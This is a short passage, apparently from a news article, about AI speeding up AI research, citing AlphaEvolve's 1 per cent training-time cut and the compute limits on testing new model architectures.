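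AI has already made some improvements to AI. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes programs and tests them automatically, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work like this, where tests are quick and cheap. But such gains can run out. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can be made at most twice as fast.

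New architectures take much more computing power to test, because researchers may have to train large models to find out whether a design is better. Faster and more numerous researchers could propose many more designs, but to test them they would need either more computing power or a reliable way to predict from small models which designs are worth training at full size.
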